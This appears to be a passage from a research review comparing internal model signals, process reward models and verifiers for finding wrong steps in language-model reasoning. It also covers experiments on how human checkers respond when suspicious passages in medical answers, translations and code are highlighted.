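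Min and colleagues report that TokenHD leads Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that scored 34.6, by 30 points. To get token scores from the reward model, they gave every token in a step the step's score, which puts the model at a serious disadvantage. If a step has 30 tokens and the labels mark 10 of them as wrong, a verifier that flags exactly the right step has a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%, for an F1 of 50. The labels also mark later independent errors, not only the first. The result shows that TokenHD marks narrower passages, but not that it is better at identifying the wrong step.

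TokenHD's AUROC on the faulty MATH solutions was 0.89, with tokens pooled across all solutions. That is encouraging for a ranking, but it doesn't give the hit rate for a reader who checks three tokens. The detector was trained on solutions from GPT-4o mini and did less well on those from other models, with its F1 falling to 41.4 on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Internal signals and verifiers on the same solutions

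Ni and colleagues made the most relevant comparison. Their probes, also known as uncertainty heads, scored each step from the hidden states and often matched process reward models on the same steps. This is a strong argument for using a probe if a developer already has the hidden states. However, the comparison may favor the probe when one judge supplies both the training and test labels, because the probe has learned that judge's criteria for an error and process reward models trained elsewhere have not.

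The rough comparison from Cheung and colleagues' work, in which a process reward model did better than the computational graphs, points the other way.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, compared hidden states with text verifiers for a different job, choosing the best of eight answers to the same problem. HSRM takes the hidden state at the end of each step and passes the sequence through a small network with about two million parameters, which returns one score for the whole answer. In training, it learns to put right answers above wrong ones by reducing

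log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the score of a right answer and s₂ the score of a wrong answer to the same problem. The quantity is small when s₁ is well above s₂. Because both answers address the same question, HSRM can't succeed merely by recognizing hard questions.

HSRM matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and problem set. It came close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, on school mathematics while using roughly 100,000 times less computation per answer, but the larger model stayed ahead on harder problems. In another test, HSRM had a within-problem AUROC of 0.71, compared with only 0.52 for a text verifier of about the same size. That gap overstates the benefit of using hidden states, because the text verifier had to be trained to process language from scratch, while HSRM used hidden states from a model already trained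 on language.

HSRM does not locate errors. It picks the answer with the highest overall score out of eight, which doesn't require identifying the step where the others went wrong. For models that reason at length before answering, HSRM separated right from wrong answers better when it ignored the reasoning trace, although a reader looking for the error needs that trace. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC within problems was 0.88 with only the final answer text and 0.67 with the trace included. Li and Zhu suggest that the hidden states during the reasoning reflect ideas that the model later drops.

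Min and colleagues got an even odder result when they used TokenHD to choose among ten solutions. The best rule used only the lowest error probability of any token in each solution, so it ignored every suspicious token. It chose a right answer in 35.2% of cases, compared with 31.8% for the average over all tokens and 25.8% for taking the most common answer.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

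A fair test applies the internal signal and the verifier to the same traces, written by the model whose signal is under test. The labels should come from people, or at least from a model unrelated to the verifier. Both methods should flag the same number of steps, so if the signal can flag three, the verifier should flag the three it rates most suspicious. This is easy with a process reward model but takes several runs with a judge. The two methods should also use the same amount of compute and labeling effort, or the report should state how much each used, including the labeling needed to train a probe. The same table should include results for rules based on position and length.

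Published scores rarely meet these conditions, and the following ones can't be compared with each other.

| Score | Method | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | STIM | At least one of three tokens is wrong, within a step already flagged as wrong |
| 54% | Adversarial perturbation | At least one of three tokens lies in the first wrong step of a wrong solution |
| 85% | Opus 5.5, tested by Theron | The exact first wrong step, with a reference solution |
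| 83.9 | GPT-5.4, tested by Wang, Singh and colleagues | Balanced F1 over all the steps of hard solutions |
| 64.6 | TokenHD, by Min and colleagues | Overlap with all the wrong tokens in faulty solutions |
| 86% | HSRM, by Li and Zhu | Right answer chosen from eight attempts at a school problem |

Opus 5.5's 85% and GPT-5.4's 83.9 can't be used to rank the two models, because the problems, the help each model received and the scoring all differ. The 31-point gap between the judge and adversarial perturbation also isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The judge had the harder task of naming one step, but it had the reference solution and is a far more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama whose probabilities the perturbation method used. Wu and colleagues' F1 differs from the ProcessBench F1 because they calculate it from precision and recall on sound solutions.

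### Entropy as a pointer for an auditor

The internal signal can also be used to choose which steps the verifier checks. *MedEvo* does this when training models to answer questions about medical images. When an answer is wrong, the program computes the entropy of every token. Each step's score, E, is the midpoint between the mean and the 90th percentile of its tokens' entropies. A second score, ΔE, is the rise in E over the average E of up to three preceding steps, and is zero for the first step. The program rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within the trace, adds them, and proposes the step with the highest sum, along with its two neighbors.

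Here is how this could go for the pencil problem, with invented values.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ΔE | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Sum after rescaling | 0.9 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The program would propose steps 2 to 4, around the surprising fraction, and just miss the wrong product in step 1. In *MedEvo*, the auditor, GPT-5.6-sol, could still find that error because it also receives the question, the images and the entire failed trace, though not the correct answer. It identifies the earliest error that mattered, marks the last valid step and writes a hint, and the original model continues from that step.

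The researchers tested the process with and without the entropy stage, using 45,000 attempts in each case. Adding the stage raised the share of repairs that passed all their checks from 19.8% to 25.2% with one attempt per trace, and from 35.8% to 40.9% with up to eight. The entropy proposal therefore seems to help by about five percentage points. But the test measured successful repairs, not how often the auditor found the right step, and a repair can fail for other reasons. Giving the auditor a random region, or always the middle of the trace, would show how much of the gain comes from entropy itself. The entropy stage also doesn't reduce how much the auditor has to read, since the auditor still gets everything.

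The share of wrong steps rose from 16.2% in the group with the lowest entropy to 64.1% in the group with the highest. This difference is useful for deciding which steps to check first, but skipping the lowest-entropy group is risky because it could still contain more errors. For example, if it had 600 steps and the highest-entropy group had 50, they would contain about 97 and 32 errors, respectively.

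False alarms do additional harm when flags go straight back to the model that wrote the solution. Theron replaced the model's stated confidence after a step with 10% or 95% and let it continue. After a wrong step, 10% led to more corrected solutions than 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 points depending on the model. After a correct step, 10% lowered the share of solved problems by up to 22.8 points. If the gain from a correct flag equaled the harm from a false one, more than half of the flags would have to be correct for flagging to help.

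### What a filter saves and what it loses

In a stricter arrangement, the verifier reads only what the filter passes on. Let r be the share of errors that the filter keeps and c the share of errors that the checker confirms when it reads them. If the checker does equally well on the errors the filter keeps and the ones it drops, then

share of errors found = r × c

If the filter keeps r = 60% of the errors and the checker finds c = 85% of the errors it reads, the pair finds r × c = 51% of all errors. The checker would find 85% if it read everything. If the filter tends to keep the obvious errors, r × c underestimates what the pair finds, but the pair can never find more than the 60% that the filter kept.

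Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much reading the filter saves. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 traces contain one wrong step each, and every trace has 20 steps. The filter sends a fifth of all steps to the checker, which wrongly rejects 1% of the correct steps it reads.

| | Steps read | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then checker | 4,000 | 51 | 39 |
| Checker on random steps | 4,000 | 17 | 40 |
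| Checker on everything | 20,000 | 85 | 199 |

If the budget covers only 4,000 checks, the filter triples the number of errors found, and any filter that beats chance would help. If the budget covers all 20,000, using the filter means missing 34 errors that checking every step would find. Finding those 34 takes 16,000 more checks, or 471 per error, and produces about five false alarms per error. At a tenth of a cent per check, that is 47 cents per error plus the time spent on false alarms, which is cheap if the error is a wrong drug dose. A person who needed 30 seconds per step would spend almost four hours on each error, which few tasks justify.

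For many verifiers, filtering also saves less than you would expect from the table. A process reward model scores all 20 steps in one pass and has to process the earlier steps to score a later one, so skipping steps saves very little. The same is true of a judge that reads the full trace and names one step. Filtering saves the most with a human checker or a model that writes a separate analysis of every step.

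A filter can also choose whole solutions, and its signal can come from the verifier itself. To choose solutions for their experts to label, Wu and colleagues ran their verifier several times on each one and measured the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. If five of eight runs flagged step 1, two flagged step 3 and one found no error, the consistency would be 5/8. The experts received the solutions with low consistency, plus a few with high consistency in case the verifier was consistently wrong. Wu and colleagues wanted to improve their training data rather than find the most errors, but the same rule could be used to choose which solutions a person checks.

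### Using the signal to set the reading order

Discarding steps loses the 34 errors, but the checker can keep every step instead. It can start with the 4,000 highest-ranked steps and continue down the list for as long as the budget lasts. It still finds 51 errors in the first 4,000 steps, and the total rises to 85 if it reaches the end. A bad ranking then delays finding errors but doesn't hide them permanently, and nobody has to choose a cutoff in advance.

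The first error the checker confirms by following the ranking may not be the earliest error in the trace. If the fraction in step 3 of the pencil problem ranks first, the checker should look at steps 1 and 2 next, whatever their rank, because the fraction follows from an earlier mistake.

Reordering the steps within each trace saves little when most traces are sound. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 traces contain no error, and a checker has to read all 18,000 of their steps to confirm that. Even a perfect order, with the wrong step first in each of the other 100 traces, would only reduce the total from 20,000 steps to 18,100. To save more, the checker has to leave some traces until last, which requires scores that are comparable between traces as well as within them.

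## What people do when suspicious passages are marked

The calculation of what a filter saves assumed that the checker finds errors equally well with and without the filter's marks. That may be true of a program, but marks can draw a person's attention to an error and can also make the unmarked text nearby look correct. Few experiments have measured these effects on reasoning traces, so much of the evidence comes from people checking medical answers, translations and computer code.

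### Medical answers marked by word, step or answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of the answers were wrong. The participants had no medical training, but most had a university degree. Before choosing yes or no, they could follow the links in the answer or search the web.

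The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

- One group saw the answers without any marks.
- The word group saw improbable words shaded red, with darker shading for lower probabilities.
- The step group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty percentage.
- The answer group saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

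| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Agreed overall | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Chose the correct answer | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The word marks raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so the extra correct choices and the extra mistakes nearly canceled out. A tool meant to expose errors should instead lower agreement with wrong answers.

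The step display reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without marks, and clicked a link for 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. The link figures are less reliable than the search figures, because elsewhere the paper gives link-click rates for the step group of 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8%.

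Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check on the answer. In the questionnaire afterward, 12 people in the step group gave reasons for not having checked anything, compared with five in the answer group and four in the word group. But the percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so reading them could not replace consulting an independent source.

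Any one of these results could be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on ten measures for each question. If the displays had no effect, about 1.5 of these 30 comparisons would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance. Six reached it, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the result for word marks only just did.

The experiment also can't show that the choice to mark words, steps or answers caused the differences. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the step and answer marks came from percentages the model generated when prompted. The visual designs differed too, and only the step display rearranged the answer into arguments for and against. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design as realistic, since each level of detail usually comes with its own method. But a diagram of arguments might have reduced searching even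 without percentages.

The marks may also have contained little useful information. The researchers did not choose answers for which the scores worked well, and they balanced the eight answers for both correctness and uncertainty. If the right and wrong answers were each split evenly between high and low uncertainty, a reader who followed the marks perfectly would have gained nothing.

### Translations edited by professionals

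Translation provides a better test of an internal signal because researchers have shown professionals highlights from such a signal and from other sources. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) involved 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The other 18 helped prepare the highlights or judged the results.

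The 24 translators worked under four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- no highlights;
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much each word's log probability varied over ten runs with random parts of the model switched off;
- highlights from XCOMET-XXL, a separate model that its developers trained on human error labels;
- highlights on text that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

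The uncertainty score closely resembles Wen and colleagues' random perturbation, and XCOMET-XXL serves as a verifier. The consensus highlights were meant to show the best that any automatic method could achieve.

To test thoroughness, the researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong acronym. Other translators later counted the errors that remained in a sample of the edited text.

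| | No highlights | Model's uncertainty | Trained detector | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 100% | 62% | 65% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Errors left in the Italian sample | 98 | 119 | 99 | 44 |
| Errors left in the Dutch sample | 101 | 84 | 134 | 120 |

The gain on planted errors is the most encouraging result in this group of studies. Each condition had 78 chances to correct a planted error (13 errors and six translators). If those chances were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 15 points, just below the gains of 16 to 19 points. Corrections by the same translator are probably related, which would make the true margin wider.

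The perfect detection rate for the uncertainty highlights is less impressive than it looks, because inserted errors can be unusually easy to detect with an internal signal.

The counts of remaining errors follow no consistent pattern. Translators who saw consensus highlights left the fewest errors in Italian, but in Dutch they left more than translators who saw no highlights. The Dutch translators who used the trained detector left 134 errors, as many as the unedited machine translation contained. Each condition had three translators, so one careless or unusually careful person can determine the result.

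Editing speed also depended mostly on the translator. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. A statistical model of editing times explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and the passage, and 41% without them. Two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them on medical texts than in a later task without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. The later task used different texts, so practice and differences in difficulty could explain part of the change.

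According to the paper's text, highlights significantly increased editing speed for Italian, but the coefficients for editing time in the accompanying table are positive, which means editing was slower.

### Why the consensus highlights did not help more

Highlights made by three professionals led to the correction of only two or three more of the 78 planted errors, even though they should be much better than automatic highlights. One reason is that professionals disagree about what needs changing. Sarti and colleagues checked how many of the edits made by translators who saw no highlights fell on text that each method would have marked. They also marked words at random for comparison but didn't show these marks to any translator.

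| Share of marked characters that translators changed without seeing marks | Random | Model's uncertainty | Trained detector | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 6% | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Dutch | 16% | 22% | 28% | 28% |

The uncertainty highlights had a lift over random marks of 1.8 in Italian and 1.4 in Dutch, and the consensus highlights had 3.0 and 1.8. All three methods therefore found places that people wanted to change. But even on the consensus highlights, another professional left at least 72% of the characters unchanged. This is partly because the researchers counted characters, and a translator who changes the ending of a highlighted word leaves most of its characters in place. The rest of the unchanged text would look like false alarms to that translator.

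The consensus highlights were a good summary of what a few experts would edit, but they also missed about a third of the planted errors, because at most one of the three professionals had changed those passages.

The possible savings were also limited because professional translators are responsible for the whole text and have to read every sentence anyway. Several said they had stopped relying on the highlights after noticing errors that weren't marked. Most also said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, despite the gain on planted errors. A first-pass filter could save more time, but only if the reader is willing to leave the low-ranked steps unread.

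### Code: improbable tokens against likely edits

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight in generated code. Thirty programmers each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights on tokens people were likely to edit. The researchers varied which program had which kind of highlight and allowed ten minutes per program.

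The researchers identified likely edits by first asking six other programmers to correct each of the same programs, then marking the tokens that at least four had changed. This is close to an answer key and would not be available for a new program. Both methods marked almost the same number of characters, 205 for low probability and 203 for likely edits.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
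|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with low-probability highlights. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), perhaps because the time limit cut off many of the slower attempts. The differences in tests passed were not significant either, which is unsurprising with 30 programmers.

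The low-probability highlights had the same weakness as token rankings in reasoning. They often fell on words that begin a new block of code, such as "def", "if" and "return", or on names that the model could have chosen freely. In one program, they missed a wrong function name and a keyword that does not exist in Python. The programmers largely disregarded these highlights, leaving the marked tokens unchanged 74% of the time, compared with 77% for the same tokens without highlights. They left tokens marked as likely edits unchanged 35% of the time, compared with 54% without highlights. Marks in plausible places therefore had a substantial effect, but people did not simply edit whatever was highlighted.

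A reader who stops at the first error marked could easily miss another, even when the mark is accurate. In one program, the only likely-edit highlight was on an extra "0". With the "0" deleted, the program passed all the supplied tests but was still wrong for one unusual input. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted that solution, after an average of 6.8 minutes. Two of the eleven people without highlights did the same, after an average of 7.5 minutes. These groups are too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake.

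### Colors that made wrong answers more convincing

Studies of people checking written reasoning have mostly used marks to make the reasoning easier to follow. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them, then displayed the tagged passages in color. In the pencil problem, "14 boxes" might have the same color in the question and in step 1. The color shows where a number came from, but not whether the calculation is right.

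Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions came from arithmetic and reading comprehension tests, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the colors, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | Without colors | With colors |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged right | 79% | 84% |
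| Wrong answers judged wrong | 72% | 55% |

The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. With about 31 students in each group, the paper's standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 17-point loss and 6 points for the 6-point gain, so the gain could easily be noise.

If both averages are accurate, the colors can improve the students' overall accuracy while causing them to miss more errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. With the colors, the students would judge 815 answers correctly instead of 782, because most answers are right and the students accept more of them. They would also accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. Overall accuracy would improve whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong.

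Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the highlights tend to make people believe an answer. A color that links a number to the question probably looks like evidence for the answer, although a model can copy 14 and 12 correctly and still multiply them wrongly. A filter that marks suspicious passages is meant to make readers doubt them instead, and its design has to make that clear. A reader who takes a highlight to mean "important" or "supported" could become less critical of the steps that need checking.

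### Checking a solution one step at a time

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested other ways to present a solution, none of which marked a step as suspicious. They divided 125 undergraduates among four formats: ordinary text, text that appears one step at a time, a code-like list of calculations, and a graph whose arrows link the quantities. The three interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own color.

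Each student checked ten solutions to school math problems, each four to seven steps long. Nine of the ten contained an error that other researchers had inserted. Students judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

| | Ordinary text | Text by steps | Code-like list | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the solution | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
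| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first measure, better than the average for any format. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can't show whether the new formats made students better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or just more likely to call a solution wrong. Identifying the faulty step is a stronger measure, because a guess among four to seven steps would usually fail. Students scored 19 points higher on this measure with the graph than with ordinary text, so layout alone may help readers find errors.

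The differences in time were not significant when Zhou and colleagues compared the formats in pairs. The paper gives the same overall test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time. Three separate sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of those results are probably misprints. The pairwise tests for verdicts and faulty steps have their own values and favor all three interactive formats.

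Zhou and colleagues' study and Nguyen and colleagues' study both used colors, with apparently opposite results, but their tasks were quite different. Zhou and colleagues' students had no time limit, had to name a faulty step and saw errors in almost every solution, all of which encourage careful reading. The interactive formats also changed several things besides color, so those other changes could have helped while the colors were useless or even harmful.

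### Steps flagged by fact-checking and logic

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspected errors using external checks rather than internal signals. ReasonDiag treats each sentence of a reasoning trace as a step and has a language model identify the earlier steps it depends on. For factual claims, it searches the web for evidence. For logical claims, it translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the step follows from the premises.

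The display shows flagged steps in red and, unlike a ranked list, draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. In the pencil problem, a reader who noticed the odd fraction in step 3 could follow an arc back to the product in step 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the flags on 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 human-labeled traces. The flags had 31% precision and 80% recall, compared with 43% precision and 66% recall for GPT-5 with a simple prompt for judging each sentence. The researchers deliberately accepted more false alarms, reasoning that a reader can dismiss a false flag more easily than search a long trace for a missed error.

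Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.3 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. In a 97-step solution to a subtraction problem, a mathematics student followed the red arcs back from the wrong answer to a digit that the model had failed to reduce after borrowing. Other users found the display crowded when one step affected many others.

These ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it helped them find more errors. The user study had no comparison group reading the same traces as plain text, and it didn't measure errors found or time saved. People also tend to rate a new tool generously just after a guided demonstration.

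### Whether unmarked text looks safe

Readers who assume that a filter has caught most errors may skim whatever it leaves unmarked. This could explain why word-level marks increased agreement in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. A fluent answer can be wrong and still contain only a few improbable words, so most of it remains unmarked.

The translation study allows a direct comparison of how people treat the same unmarked passage with and without marks elsewhere on the page. The table shows how much of the unhighlighted text translators changed, calculated from Sarti and colleagues' published rates.

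| Highlights | Italian, saw highlights | Italian, saw none | Dutch, saw highlights | Dutch, saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty | 11% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Trained detector | 14% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Consensus | 8% | 3% | 6% | 11% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the remaining text less than those who saw none, which fits the idea well. But the Italian translators who saw highlights edited more everywhere. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may matter. A simpler possibility is that the three Italian translators without highlights happened to edit lightly.

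The programming study offers no further support, because highlighting likely edits changed what programmers did to the marked code but had little visible effect on the rest. Programmers left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when they saw highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when they saw none. The second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. Excluding those tokens, using the paper's other percentages, gives about 87%, nearly the same as with highlights.

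Readers may skim unmarked text, a reasonable concern that these experiments neither confirm nor rule out. Skimming matters most for confident errors, which a filter based on probabilities leaves unmarked. A reader who trusts the filter would be less likely to find them than someone reading without marks.

### What false alarms cost

The most obvious drawback of a false alarm is the time it takes to check. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 errors and ReasonDiag performs as it did on average in its test. It would flag about 80 errors and 182 correct steps. At 30 seconds per flag, a reader would spend 131 minutes checking them, or about 98 seconds for each error found. With the GPT-5 prompt, the reader would check 152 flags in 76 minutes and find 66 errors, or about 69 seconds for each. Finding the 14 additional errors with ReasonDiag would therefore take nearly four extra minutes per error.

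People can avoid losing much time to false alarms by ignoring the marks, and some clearly did. One programmer called the low-probability highlights noise, and on average programmers did not take significantly longer with these highlights than with none. But people who ignore the marks also get no help from the correct ones. The value of a filter therefore depends on whether people still trust it after the first few flags, which a precision score doesn't measure.

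False alarms can also lead to unnecessary changes. Italian translators with highlights edited 12% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without. In the groups that used the two automatic methods, the extra editing did not leave fewer errors. Some of it may have replaced one acceptable wording with another. Similarly, a person checking a reasoning trace might change a valid step because a highlight made it look doubtful.

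### Marks and the reader's own knowledge

People may leave an error uncorrected even when it is marked. In the translation study, the uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators corrected only 60% of them. In the notation of the previous section, the filter kept r = 100% of these errors and the checkers caught c = 60%. A better ranking could not have improved the result, because every error was already marked.

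The correction rate varied with the kind of error. All six translators who saw the uncertainty highlights corrected a word-for-word translation of a game title. Only one corrected a wrong acronym, the same number as in the group without highlights. A strange title is easy to recognize, but a wrong acronym may look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the subject or compare it with the original.

The participants who judged medical answers had a harder task because they had no medical training and a web search did not always help. One person reported checking the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but chose correctly on only half of the questions. More frequent or more accurate marks would have shown such a reader which answers to reject, but would not have made the medical claims easier to judge.

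Programmers also wanted to know what to do about a highlight, since it could mean that they should delete a token, replace it or add something nearby. A mark on "158" in the pencil problem needs no explanation because the reader can multiply 14 by 12, but if the mark is on a line that applies an unfamiliar theorem, the reader may only be able to guess. A verifier's explanation could help here, and ReasonDiag does something similar by showing the evidence or premises behind each flag.

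### An experiment on ranked reasoning steps

None of these studies compared how well people check reasoning when passages are marked by an internal signal's ranking, by a verifier, and at random. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but without one there is no direct measurement of how much these rankings help a human reader. The translation study comes closest. Translators corrected 60% of the planted errors whether the highlights came from an internal signal or a trained detector, but the study used translations rather than reasoning, and nobody saw the random highlights.

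Random marks are an important control because any mark can make people read more carefully. If readers find 50% of errors without marks, 58% with random marks and 60% with marks from an internal signal, eight points of the ten-point gain come from having marks at all and only two from where the signal places them. Without the random-mark group, all ten points would appear to come from the signal.

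*U-Lens* (2026) gave eighteen regular users of language models long answers and a limited number of chances to verify statements. They had to choose which statements to check, then prepare a more reliable version for someone else. The researchers compared their interface with one that showed confidence cues. The same design could test rankings of reasoning steps, with random marks and a verifier's marks as additional conditions.

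A convincing study would use errors the model made itself, include many reasoning traces without errors, and give each group the same number of marks. Besides time and errors found, the researchers would need to record how often people rejected correct steps and how often they missed unmarked errors.

A study comparing four conditions (no marks, random marks, internal signal and verifier) would need about 430 people, more than any of the studies above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in errors found, it would need about 384 independent checks of faulty traces per condition. If each person checks ten such traces and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the value Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their study, each condition needs about 108 people. The study would need more people if the signal's advantage over random marks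 is smaller than ten points.
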